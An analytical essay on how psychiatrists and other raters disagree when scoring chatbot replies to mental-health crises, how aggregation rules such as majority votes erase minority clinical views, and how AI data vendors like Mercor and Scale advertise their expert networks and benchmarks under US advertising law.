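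This doesn't establish that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who scores every prompt between 90 and 100 always counts as consistent under the 15-point rule, even if they barely read the prompts. Such raters may partly explain the link between consistency and higher scores. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a trained model. They found that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that a rater's background or personality did little to predict them. A vendor therefore couldn't solve the problem simply by recruiting different people.

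The study didn't vary pay or time, and clinicians may well be more consistent than the public when they judge familiar dangers. But it does suggest that a vendor who leaves no time for a second look will miss some judgments that would have changed. If a psychologist would call a reply dangerous on one reading and acceptable on another, the developer normally sees only her first answer. Hurried experts might also become more permissive, if deadlines make them less consistent and the pattern in PluriHarms holds for them. Fear of removal could instead make their ratings more cautious. The two effects could cancel out in a project's average while leaving many individual conversations with the wrong label.

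## What happens when experts disagree

Suppose three psychiatrists score a chatbot's reply to a suicidal man from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe). Two give it a 5 and the third gives it a 2. The third may have misread the reply, or may have noticed a danger that the others missed. All three may also have read it carefully but disagree about what a chatbot should do.

A safety classifier usually needs one label per reply, so if three psychiatrists score a reply 5, 5 and 2, someone has to combine their scores. The average is 4, the majority's score is 5, and a cautious developer might use the lowest score, 2. The right choice depends on why the psychiatrists disagreed, which the scores alone don't show.

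### Catching careless raters

Vendors and researchers usually start by trying to rule out carelessness. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists common methods, such as removing raters who do poor work and discarding answers given improbably fast. Another is to mix in questions that the organisers have already answered.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project on offensive tweets that used several checks on its raters. Each batch of 40 questions included one that told the rater which answer to give, two repeated tweets to test whether the rater answered consistently, and two tweets that the researchers had already labelled. The researchers threw out any batch that failed at least two of these five checks, which removed 12 percent of the data. For the tweets they labelled themselves, they chose ones on which they expected no disagreement, so a careful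 rater with unusual opinions could still pass.

Meta took a similar approach when it hired people through a vendor to compare chatbot responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project removed more than 350 raters and collected data from 3,603. In one check, a user asked for a school science essay, but only one of the four responses was an essay, and the others were about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. Meta also removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons for their choices or seemed to have written them with AI. It told raters to give their own opinions, and none of these checks required them to agree with each other.

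Other filters do remove disagreement. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), people scored the quality of explanations from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped raters who always gave the same score, and any explanation whose scores had a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) above 1.25. Scores of 5, 5 and 2 have a standard deviation of at least 1.4, so this rule would remove the reply to the suicidal man from the dataset, along with the third psychiatrist's warning.

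Organisers can also select raters who have agreed with others before. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) used 600 crowd workers chosen this way. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.12 out of 1 on the quality of arguments, but 0.83 on whether an argument was for or against its topic. They were evidently paying attention, so their low agreement about quality is poor evidence of carelessness.

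After careless ratings are removed, someone has to settle the remaining disagreements, a step called adjudication. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI systems that act in the physical world handle risks, two experts scored 400 responses separately and then resolved their differences to produce consensus labels. The researchers correctly calculated agreement from the experts' first scores, since scores taken after the differences were resolved would show perfect agreement.

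*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which tests automated safety judges, used a quicker method. Two people labelled the responses, and one of them settled all 29 disagreements. This is cheap and consistent, but the hardest labels come from one person.

### Two ways to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, but this can be misleading because people sometimes agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

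alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two psychiatrists label 100 replies as safe or unsafe and disagree on 20. If each called half of the replies unsafe, chance would produce about 50 disagreements, so alpha is 1 − 20/50, or 0.60. But suppose each called only 10 replies unsafe, with none in common. They still disagree on 20, but chance would produce only about 18 disagreements, so alpha is about −0.11, even though they agree on 80 percent of the replies in both cases.

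The intraclass correlation (ICC) is useful for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than between raters or from random error. An ICC of 1 means the raters give identical scores. In the version that researchers usually apply to chatbot ratings, a psychiatrist who always scores a point lower than her colleagues reduces the ICC, even if she ranks the replies in the same order.

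The ICC also depends on how much the replies differ in the scores they deserve. If nearly all of them deserve a 4, small disagreements between raters can produce a very low ICC.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues used both measures to test whether psychiatrists agree about chatbot safety. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the users described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90. Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session to practise and discuss the scale. Each then scored all 360 replies independently, without knowing which model had written them. This produced 1,080 annotations, each with eight factors scored from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

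| Factor | ICC | Alpha | Average score, A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 / 3.54 / 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 / 3.96 / 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 / 3.94 / 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 / 3.78 / 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 / 3.65 / 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 / 3.76 / 3.69 |
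| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 / 3.73 / 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 / 3.72 / 3.54 |

A common guideline treats an ICC below 0.40 as poor, and all eight factors fell below that. Boundaries, which covers how clearly a chatbot explains its limits and when it recommends professional help, had the lowest ICC. Psychiatrist A's average score on this factor was 1.69 points higher than C's. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

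Disagreement was also higher on some of the most dangerous topics. The average distance between a psychiatrist's score and the group's mean was 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed replies were about suicide or self-harm. Disagreement was marginally higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations than for those about suicide, although according to the paper's abstract, suicide and self-harm divided the psychiatrists more than any other category. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point.

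The researchers then interviewed the psychiatrists and identified three clinical outlooks. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly lenient if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B wanted replies that would keep people engaged and help them seek care, and worried that a cold but safe reply would make someone close the chat. Psychiatrist C put more weight on users' cultures and circumstances, and thought a chatbot that couldn't know these things should say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional.

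Averaging can produce a label that nobody intended. In the rubric, a 4 for boundaries means that the chatbot clearly states its role and recommends professional care where needed, while a 2 means that it gives no disclaimer and strays into diagnosis or treatment. If psychiatrist A gives a reply a 4 and psychiatrist C gives it a 2, the average is 3. A 3 means that the chatbot gives a partial disclaimer but is still a bit too directive, and neither psychiatrist judged the reply that way.

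### How much three raters can show

Jafari and colleagues fairly call their result an existence proof, meaning that serious disagreement occurred in at least one careful study. They can't estimate how common each outlook is among psychiatrists, because only one person represented each. C may score boundaries strictly because of a cultural orientation, or because C is a strict person who happens to have that orientation. Separating these explanations would take several psychiatrists with each outlook.

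Some evidence suggests that the disagreement extends beyond these three. The researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, and Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* reports that the audience split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. But the poll was informal, the audience had come to hear about disagreement, and the article doesn't give the questions or the counts.

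Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once, so it is unclear how often they would have changed their scores on a second rating. Ghafouri and colleagues found that many members of the public rate similar prompts inconsistently. If psychiatrists do this too, part of their disagreement is random error. It can't all be random error, because that wouldn't make C give the same low score 332 times.

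Another probable reason for the low ICCs is that most of the replies were decent. On both harm factors, all three psychiatrists' average scores were close to 4 or higher, which left little variation between replies for them to agree about. Across the whole study, a typical score was about half a point from the group's mean. Saying that psychiatrists usually differ by a point or so on a five-point scale sounds less alarming than reporting an ICC of 0.16, though both describe the same data.

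The dispute over boundaries may come partly from the rubric, although the paper argues that it is a conflict of values that no amount of calibration would remove. None of the score descriptions fits a chatbot that never mentions being an AI but also never diagnoses anyone and sensibly recommends a doctor. A seems to have rewarded the recommendation and C to have penalised the missing disclaimer. If the rubric had included a separate question about each, A and C would probably have given the same answers. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the developer would have known exactly what they disagreed about.

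The paper's reading of the harm scores also conflicts with the rubric, in which a 5 means no foreseeable harm. The paper takes C's high scores to mean that C saw more potential for harm than the other raters did, which would fit C's strictness elsewhere. If C followed the rubric, C saw the least potential for harm of the three raters, but also rated the replies lowest on empathy and on explaining their limits. Those opinions are compatible, since a reply can be harmless without being empathetic or clear about its limits.

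### Why other clinicians agreed more

Clinicians agreed much more closely in the validation study of VERA-MH, the test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Bentley and colleagues found an alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.15 for all of the psychiatrists' scores in Jafari's study.

Of the 450 sets of three ratings, 336 were unanimous and 113 split two to one. In the last set, all three ratings differed, and the psychologist's became the consensus. An automated judge, GPT-4o, reached an alpha of 0.81 against this consensus. A majority is less noisy than an individual and therefore easier to match, so this score doesn't mean GPT-4o was better than the clinicians. When the researchers added GPT-4o to the clinicians as an extra rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as without it.

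Several differences between the studies could explain the gap:

| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Single replies, mostly rated low in harm | Conversations of up to 20 turns, with about a quarter of ratings in the most harmful category |
| Form | Eight scores from 1 to 5 | 30 specific items, which determine one of four categories on each dimension |
| Raters | Three psychiatrists chosen for their differences | Six psychologists and therapists from one company |
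| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training, calibration and feedback during the project |

The clinicians probably agreed partly because some chatbots did well and others failed badly. Agreement barely changed when the researchers removed the automatic ratings, which could have inflated it. The form assigns these ratings when the user is in no danger, marking most dimensions as not relevant.

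The rating form settles some disagreements before clinicians use it. VERA-MH rates a chatbot as suboptimal if it fails to remind the user that it is an AI, which was C's position in the disagreement with A. Psychiatrist A could apply that rule accurately while thinking it unnecessary, and the study would count this as agreement. The 0.77 is therefore good evidence that clinicians can apply this rubric consistently after training, but much weaker evidence that they would have written the same rubric.

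Even so, when two clinicians chose different categories, the most common combination was "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm", which accounted for 27.5 percent of disagreements. Depending on the model, the automated judges also missed between 15 and 23 percent of the cases that the clinicians' consensus put in the most harmful category. A developer who looked only at the alpha of 0.81 wouldn't know this.

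The two teams could find out how much the form matters by swapping materials. Jafari's psychiatrists would use the VERA-MH form to rate the 90 conversations, and the Spring Health clinicians would score the 360 replies on the eight factors. If agreement was high whenever people used the VERA-MH form, the form would explain most of it. If the Spring Health clinicians agreed with each other on both tasks, their shared employer and training would be a more likely explanation.

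### What OpenAI's percentages mean

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 of its models' responses to serious mental health situations. They agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a response was desirable. OpenAI called this "fair inter-rater reliability" and acknowledged that experts sometimes disagree.

OpenAI's 77 percent isn't directly comparable to VERA-MH's 0.77, because the first is a raw percentage and the second is corrected for chance. If the experts called half of the responses undesirable, OpenAI's range corresponds to an alpha of about 0.42 to 0.54. If they called only a fifth undesirable, alpha falls to between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI didn't publish the share, so outsiders can't do the conversion properly. Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) give a real example of the difference in *PADMÉ*, a study of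 automated judges, where two sets of two-way choices matched 73.3 percent of the time but had an alpha of 0.468.

This much disagreement doesn't undermine OpenAI's main finding, that experts saw 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired responses from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. Random mistakes tend to make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose 40 percent of the old model's responses and 20 percent of the new model's are really undesirable, a reduction of half. If each expert misjudges 15 percent of responses at random, two experts will agree about 75 percent of the time, in line with OpenAI's range. They will call 43 percent of the old responses and 29 percent of the new ones undesirable, so the reduction will look like only a third.

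Systematic disagreement is more concerning. If some clinicians prefer replies that refer people to a hotline and others prefer replies that keep them talking, the size of the improvement depends on how many clinicians from each group OpenAI asked.

### Talking it over

A natural response to disagreement is to let the experts discuss it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with ten AI safety researchers who judged research proposals. The subject is far from psychiatry, but the study measured agreement before and after discussion and recorded what the researchers argued about.

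Four researchers scored each set of proposals. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The study measured how often a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair, whom they hadn't spoken to. This is a good design because two people who persuade each other of something silly won't agree with the other pair any more often.

Agreement was 53 percent before discussion and 49 percent after, where 50 percent is chance, according to the detailed results in Baig and colleagues. The headline figure of 68 percent after discussion counts only judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence, which came from 65 of the 353 comparisons. Discussion seems to have helped people who ended up confident, or helped them recognise when they should be confident.

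For the final test, the researchers kept only confident judgments in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other, and they limited how often a proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77 percent. The correct answer for each pair is one confident researcher's preference. These choices are sensible for a test that needs right answers, but the results can't show how a model handles proposals that divide researchers.

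*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes a less strict rule for a different test. Items with less than 60 percent agreement stay in the dataset, where other people can at least find them, but they are labeled "ambiguous" and don't count towards the main score.

The recorded discussions are perhaps the most useful part of TASTE. In 17 percent of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. Another 20 percent came from confusing text, ambiguity about the task or ignorance of earlier work. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work, and in 21 percent they weighed the proposal's merits differently.

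More than a third of the disagreements came from problems that clearer writing or better information might fix, and more than two-fifths came from differences that would remain even if everyone understood the proposal. If psychiatrists disagree for similar reasons, neither of the simple accounts of disagreement is right. A vendor could collect the same information cheaply by having pairs of clinicians discuss a sample of disputed replies and note why they disagreed.

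### What a majority vote erases

Most projects ask several experts and take the average or majority answer rather than investigate each disagreement. This works very well when the experts make independent mistakes about a question with a right answer. If each expert is right 80 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 90 percent of the time and a majority of nine 98 percent.

The same arithmetic has a different effect when experts hold different views. Suppose 40 percent of psychiatrists think a particular kind of reply is unsafe, 60 percent think it is fine, and none of them is making a mistake. The developer picks psychiatrists at random and uses the majority's label.

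| Number of experts | Majority is right, if each expert is right 80% of the time | Majority calls the reply unsafe, if 40% of experts hold that view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% |
| 9 | 98% | 27% |
| 25 | more than 99.9% | 15% |

Two psychiatrists in five hold the minority opinion, and with three experts it still decides about a third of the labels. A developer who pays for 25 experts gets much more consistent data but nearly eliminates that opinion from it. The finished labels look equally clean whether the extra raters removed noise or a minority opinion.

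Reliability statistics can also hide disagreement. The ICC of an average rises with the number of raters. Jafari's psychiatrists had an ICC of 0.269 across all their scores, but the average of nine similar psychiatrists would reach about 0.77, which is excellent by the usual guideline. Even for boundaries, 32 psychiatrists would be enough to pass 0.75. That would mean a second group of 32 would produce similar averages, though the psychiatrists in each group could still disagree with one another.

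When experts split 60–40 between two replies, a reward model trained on every individual vote preserves that split as a gap of about 0.41 between the replies' scores. But the chatbot is then trained to favour whichever reply scores higher. In the standard method, a penalty discourages the chatbot from straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In theory, training multiplies the odds of the better-scoring reply by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a typical value, the odds rise by a factor of nearly 60, so a chatbot that started out equally likely to give either reply would give the majority's favourite about 98 percent of the time.

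Instead of using a majority vote, the developer could label a reply unsafe if any of three psychiatrists objects, or only if all three do. With the same 40 percent minority, the first rule labels 78 percent of these replies unsafe and the second only 6 percent. But the first rule also blocks more harmless replies. If each psychiatrist mistakenly objects to 10 percent of them, it will block 27 percent, compared with 3 percent under a majority vote. Jafari and colleagues are right to call aggregation a policy choice, because someone has to decide whether missing a danger is worse than blocking a helpful reply. In practice, an engineer may make that decision by picking a default setting.

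### Choosing one reply

The strongest objection to preserving expert disagreement is that a chatbot can send only one reply to a suicidal teenager, even when experts differ on what it should say. Some of the proposed remedies address this problem better than others.

A developer could convene a panel of experts to agree on a single rule. The panel would probably also catch misreadings and gaps in the rubric. Jafari and colleagues worry that long discussion produces conformity, and that one psychiatrist would have to abandon a defensible philosophy. The TASTE results suggest that discussion may not produce much agreement. A panel could reduce conformity by recording each member's opinion before and after the discussion, as TASTE did, so that anyone could see who had changed their mind.

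Publishing the distribution of votes avoids pressuring anyone. Meta's dataset keeps the separate choices of at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can try different aggregation rules. The instructions for generating its prompts excluded mental health, so the dataset can't be used to study how people divide over crisis replies. Ten votes also give only a rough picture of any one item. If 40 percent of people hold a view, two or fewer out of ten will express it about one time in six. And a distribution doesn't determine what the chatbot should say, so this remedy has to be combined with another.

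Developers could also train a separate model for each outlook. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical framework before they begin, so that a developer can learn from each group separately and choose the one that suits the product. This makes sense for a crisis service, which knows why people contact it. It also works for matters of taste. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone who has suffered a loss might want either a religious or a secular response, and a chatbot could reasonably follow that preference. But a general chatbot can't easily tell whether a user is idly curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger, and a teenager in crisis may prefer the less safe reply. Separate models also require enough experts with each outlook, and three raters are too few.

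Jafari and colleagues also recommend treating disagreement as a warning. When experts are divided about a kind of conversation, the chatbot could behave more conservatively or pass the conversation to a person. Human review makes sense where enough trained people are available. Telling the chatbot to be more conservative is less helpful, because the experts may disagree about which reply is the cautious one. One expert might want to end a risky conversation with a referral, while another fears that the user will leave and not seek help again.

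The remaining option is for the developer to choose a policy openly. OpenAI's internal guides to model behaviour are choices of this kind, and so is VERA-MH's rule about reminding users that they are talking to an AI. The developer would say which rule it adopted and how many of its experts disagreed. This meets the objection because the chatbot gives one answer and everyone knows where it came from. It also makes the company responsible for the decision, whereas an average makes the decision look like an automatic result of the psychiatrists' scores. The drawback is that a company may choose the rule that is cheapest or protects it best in court, even if it is a bad rule.

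When a choice is open, one reply can sometimes satisfy both sides. A chatbot can briefly mention that it is an AI and also recommend a doctor, which might satisfy both psychiatrists A and C. Unlike averaging their scores, this lets each psychiatrist judge whether the actual reply is acceptable. It works only if the reply is short enough for someone in distress to take in.

Researchers could test the predictions behind some of these disputes. B thinks a cold reply will discourage people from seeking help, and C thinks users need an explicit reminder of what a chatbot can't do. A developer could randomly vary the reminder in conversations where nobody appears to be in immediate danger, then ask consenting users a month later whether they had contacted a professional. The results wouldn't settle how much weight to give a user's independence or culture, but they would give psychiatrists who disagreed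 only about the reminder's effect a reason to change their scores.

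## What vendors claim about their experts and how the claims affect the data

All three psychiatrists in Jafari's study were certified, yet they agreed poorly about which chatbot replies were safe. A developer who knows that a rater is a psychiatrist therefore still doesn't know how reliable her ratings will be. But vendors' websites are full of credentials, which are much easier to advertise than reliability.

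An outsider with access to the records could check some of the vendors' claims, such as how many contractors hold a licence or worked last week. Other claims depend on what the vendor means by "expert" or "network". Testing a claim that expert data makes models better or safer requires comparing models trained on it with models trained on other data.

### Counting experts

In November 2026 Foody wrote that Mercor had "more than five million experts in our network getting paid" to train AI models. Mercor pays out $4 million a day, which would be about 80 cents each for five million people. For the 30,000 contractors in The Star's report, it would be about $133 each, a believable day's earnings for part-time work. Most of the five million have therefore probably only signed up or applied, though Foody doesn't say whom he counts.

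Sacra gives figures for some of the steps in between. They may be older than Foody's, so growth could explain part of the gap.

| Who is counted | Number | Share of five million |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in Mercor's "network" | 5,000,000+ | 100% |
| Professionals in its talent pool | 300,000+ | 6% |
| Contractors it has ever hired | 100,000+ | 2% |
| Contractors it pays on a typical day | 30,000 | 0.6% |

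Mercor has also changed how it uses the word "expert". In an older recruitment text, it claimed "more than 30,000 experts in our network", which matches the number of people at work. On its current company page, it advertises more than five million domain experts and says further down that "tens of thousands" are earning money.

Scale AI's numbers vary just as much. Its undated sales page, *The human experts behind frontier AI*, advertises "millions of experts" in more than 120 countries. Outlier, the platform where Scale's contractors find work, lists 900,000 "verified" experts in 52 countries on its page *Where the world's foremost experts shape the future of AI*, though the page still contains template text and may be a draft. In an earlier interview, Outlier's general manager told Fast Company Middle East that the platform had paid tens of thousands of freelancers over roughly a year.

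The vendor micro1 first advertised a talent pool of 25,000 and later one of 50,000. In autumn 2026, micro1's *Expert support program* put the number of experts "actively contributing" in the tens of thousands. That claim is more useful because it refers to people who are working, but a developer building a safety test about suicidal teenagers would still need to know how many of them are child psychiatrists.

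### Degrees and famous employers

Degrees and licences are the easiest claims to check, because universities and licensing boards can confirm them. An older post by Scale AI gives unusually specific figures. Of Outlier's American contributors, 79 percent had a bachelor's degree, and of those, 22 percent had a master's and 8 percent a PhD. That means about 17 percent of all the American contributors had a master's and 6 percent a PhD. More than a third of American adults have a bachelor's degree, so the contributors' rate was closer to double the national rate, not more than triple as Scale claimed.

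Scale's newer sales page drops the percentages and advertises alumni of every Ivy League university and employees of more than 60 percent of the Fortune 500. There are eight Ivy League universities, and 60 percent of the Fortune 500 is 300 companies, so a vendor could truthfully make both claims with about 300 people. That would be 0.03 percent of a network of one million experts.

Surge AI's website mentions Supreme Court litigators, Oxford linguists, Navy SEALs and Olympic athletes, according to Fast Company Middle East. Its chief executive, Edwin Chen, also said that people with more general knowledge still contribute, so a developer can't tell from these examples who will rate its own data. Most roles in Handshake's AI programme require graduate-level expertise, but a separate listing for AI trainers was open to students working towards an associate's degree.

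Even a correct credential helps only if the person who holds it does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for AI training platforms, including Outlier. Someone who buys one of these accounts could work under another person's verified degree.

Citing documents obtained by the magazine Inc., Futurism reports that Scale's "Bulba Experts" programme, which trained Google's AI, was supposed to use authorities in relevant fields, but that contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and GPT-written text over 11 months in 2023 and 2024. Scale disputes the story. In a statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), its spokesperson said that Scale had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything. If so, Google's data may have been fine, but the programme's name was still a poor guide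 to who had worked on it.

### Whether expert data makes models better

Mercor has published the most evidence for a claim of this kind. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes an experiment with Applied Compute, a company that trains AI models. Applied Compute trained an open model on 874 tasks written by Mercor's experts, then tested it on APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark of office work in law, banking and consulting. Before training, the model completed 3.8 percent of the test tasks on a single attempt. Training nearly doubled that rate, but the model still failed more than 92 percent of the time. In September, Mercor (2026) reported a larger percentage-point gain with a stronger model, from 16 to 27 percent after training on 1,928 tasks.

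In the earlier experiment, Mercor kept the training tasks and their simulated offices separate from the test, so the model couldn't memorise the answers. Both results are good evidence that practising on Mercor's tasks improves a model's score on Mercor's test. But they compare a model before and after training, so they can't show how much the writers' expertise contributed. To measure that, Mercor would have to train a second copy of the model on the same number of tasks by less qualified writers, such as law students instead of senior lawyers, and compare the gains. A test written by another organisation would show whether the model had become better at office work or only at the kind of tasks Mercor writes.

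The evidence on safety is much weaker. Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* claims that its data enables "safe behavior under uncertainty", but the scores published alongside that claim are for professional work and software engineering.

On an older page, Surge AI promises an "elite workforce, stunning quality" but gives no measurements. On its page about Stellar Data, Surge quotes Ethan Perez, a research scientist at Anthropic, as saying that collecting human data through Surge now feels like "launching a job on a cluster". Perez is well placed to judge, but he is praising the convenience, which doesn't show how often Surge's raters are right.

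### How a credential can change the data

Vendors recruit for impressive credentials. Surge AI has sought "professors from top ranking institutions". Mercor's product manager Osvald Nitski told Fast Company Middle East that the company sometimes looks for named individuals because so few people meet a client's requirements. Vendors may do this because such credentials sell, but that is only an inference. A client whose model can already answer ordinary graduate questions may need one of the few people who can write a harder one.

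The effect on project design is also partly documented. Dzieza reports that in what Mercor calls "world-building", lawyers or bankers play the staff of an invented company and produce a hundred or more documents. Mercor then names elite firms beside the resulting scores. The format suits experts with credentials that clients recognise, but it also produces more realistic tasks than a quiz would, and no public source shows which of these mattered more to Mercor.

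Some of Mercor's choices suggest that it cares about more than prestige. For an earlier benchmark, described in *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), it prioritised professionals who had labelled data before. It interviewed candidates for 30 to 45 minutes, then gave the successful ones a paid test of one to two hours in writing prompts and rubrics. It removed people whose work was poor. These steps select for skill at the job, which experience at a famous employer doesn't guarantee.

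A buyer who relies on credentials may also spend too little on checking. Suppose a developer has $300 for each crisis conversation. It can pay one eminent psychiatrist $300 for a rating, or three ordinary licensed clinicians $100 each. If the three are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, the psychiatrist has to be right about 90 percent of the time to match their majority vote. With one rating per conversation, the developer also can't measure agreement between raters, so it may never learn whether it chose well. But if the three clinicians tend to make the same mistakes and the psychiatrist doesn't, her rating may well be the better purchase. There is no public evidence on how often developers choose one eminent expert over several ordinary ones for safety data. Developers that run ablations are less likely to be misled by credentials.

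The phrase "clinician-informed" can have a similar effect on people who read about a finished safety test. A developer could use it for a test in which three clinicians rated every conversation, or for one in which a single clinician spent an hour commenting on a draft rubric, although the second test contains hardly any clinical judgment. No study appears to have measured how much the label increases people's trust in a test, so its influence is also an inference.

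### Benchmarks as research and as advertising

Vendors also publish tests that rank AI models. These tests are a better advertisement than a list of universities because outsiders can examine the work.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes how 256 experts from Mercor's marketplace produced 480 tasks in 33 simulated offices and wrote a rubric and a reference answer for each task. Other experts then did 96 of the tasks from scratch, which exposed minor problems in 10 percent of them, and Mercor applied the fixes to the rest of the dataset. The automated judge agreed with experts on 98.5 percent of 747 decisions about whether a response met a criterion. These checks show that people can do the tasks and that the judge applies the rubrics well, but they don't test whether another expert in the same field would have put the same criteria in a rubric.

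Publishing this much detail lets readers find mistakes, which they couldn't do with the claim about five million experts. Vidgen and colleagues report that experts overestimated how long the tasks take by 0.45 hours, or 33 percent. For the 96 tasks that people timed, the average estimate was 1.70 hours and the average real time was 1.37, a difference of 0.33 hours, or 24 percent. The mistake is trivial, and seems to come from using the average estimate for all 480 tasks instead of those 96.

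Mercor is less careful on its sales pages. On the page titled *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, Mercor describes the writers as practising professionals from firms such as McKinsey and BCG, but the paper describes those from McKinsey and BCG as former consultants. Mercor also calls the entire dataset open on that page, then says in the FAQ that the full task set stays private. Mercor has revised the benchmark since the paper, which may explain either inconsistency.

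The benchmark is useful to people who don't want to buy data. The research group Epoch AI lists it in *APEX-Agents*, and anyone who accepts the licence can inspect the original 480 tasks, though Mercor forbids using them for training. The earlier index is harder to check because Mercor keeps its 400 test cases private and publishes 100 similar examples. Keeping the test cases private prevents developers from training on the answers, but outsiders have to trust Mercor about most of the medical cases.

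These tests also help Mercor sell data. When the paper came out, the best model completed only 24 percent of the APEX-Agents tasks. A developer that wanted a better score could turn to Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data*, a catalogue with 2,620 further APEX-Agents tasks, more than five times as many as in the test. On its *APEX newsletter* page, Mercor invites readers to "source training data" from the team behind the benchmarks, and it can cite its own experiments as evidence that the data raises scores. The catalogue also includes datasets named after other organisations' tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, so low scores on those tests can bring Mercor business too.

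A weakness is worth less to a vendor once models have overcome it. The best score on APEX-Agents has since reached 84 percent, although Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* has only 240 tasks, so this score may not be comparable with the earlier one. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* points to new gaps. Mercor matched 29 benchmarks to the US Department of Labor's list of occupations and counted a task as covered if at least five test questions involved it. By that rule, 208 of 923 occupations had at least one covered task. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

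The map shows where researchers have concentrated. For example, the benchmarks cover many of the tasks that lawyers do but hardly any done by legal secretaries or court clerks. But the totals depend heavily on which tests Mercor included. It left out tests that models had nearly mastered and limited how many tests it included for each group of jobs. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look too low and calls the results provisional.

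Mercor also left out tests in which a model only answers questions or gives advice. A test of how a chatbot replies to a suicidal teenager wouldn't count, so the map's figure for healthcare practitioners, 12 of 89 occupations, is weak evidence of how much clinical safety testing exists. Mercor hopes to "help fill more gaps" that it finds, and Foody mentions in his funding announcement more than 800 American occupations with work that nobody has yet tested models on. Mercor could therefore make sales by filling gaps on its own map. A developer with a limited budget might pay for court clerks' tasks because they are on the map and spend nothing on a safety problem that nobody has mapped.

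Scale AI's best-known benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, whose contributors were mostly active researchers or professors. Scale's research director said in the company's announcement that the gaps the exam exposed provided "a roadmap for future research and development". Scale sells data for closing those gaps, and its sales page lists its leaderboards close to a "Work With Us" button. The exam had many serious errors, and Scale and its partner, the Center for AI Safety, offered rewards to people who found them. They promised to publish a list of the errors, but people who posted an error elsewhere were disqualified, and the organisers alone decided which reports were valid. Scale has a conflict of interest because it ranks companies that are also its customers, whether or not the scores are accurate.

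### Advertising law

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising. Under its substantiation policy, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before publishing it. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of evidence, such as a clinical trial, the company must have that evidence. The policy usually doesn't cover vague boasts like "stunning quality", but a company should be able to prove a claim about how many experts it is paying.

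Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, an expert who endorses a product should have the relevant expertise and should have used that expertise to examine the product about as thoroughly as others in the field would expect. The advertiser should also disclose any unexpected connection that might affect how much readers trust the endorsement. For example, micro1 displays praise from Mark Esposito, whom it labels "PhD, Harvard". Fast Company Middle East identifies Esposito as a Harvard professor who began by training AI through micro1 and is now the company's chief economist. He may have given the testimonial before taking that job, but readers would probably want to know about the job.

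The FTC has already applied these principles to AI companies. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2025) describes an order requiring Workado to drop accuracy claims it couldn't support about an AI product, notify customers, and report to the FTC for four years. A vendor that advertised an accuracy rate for its safety labels would likewise need evidence to support it.

A vendor that sells to businesses can still face FTC action for misleading claims. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI over claims about its services and the money customers could make with them. Those customers, entrepreneurs and small businesses, lost roughly $19 million, according to the FTC's complaint. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), cites a later action against the marketing company CMG as further evidence that the FTC will act when businesses are misled.

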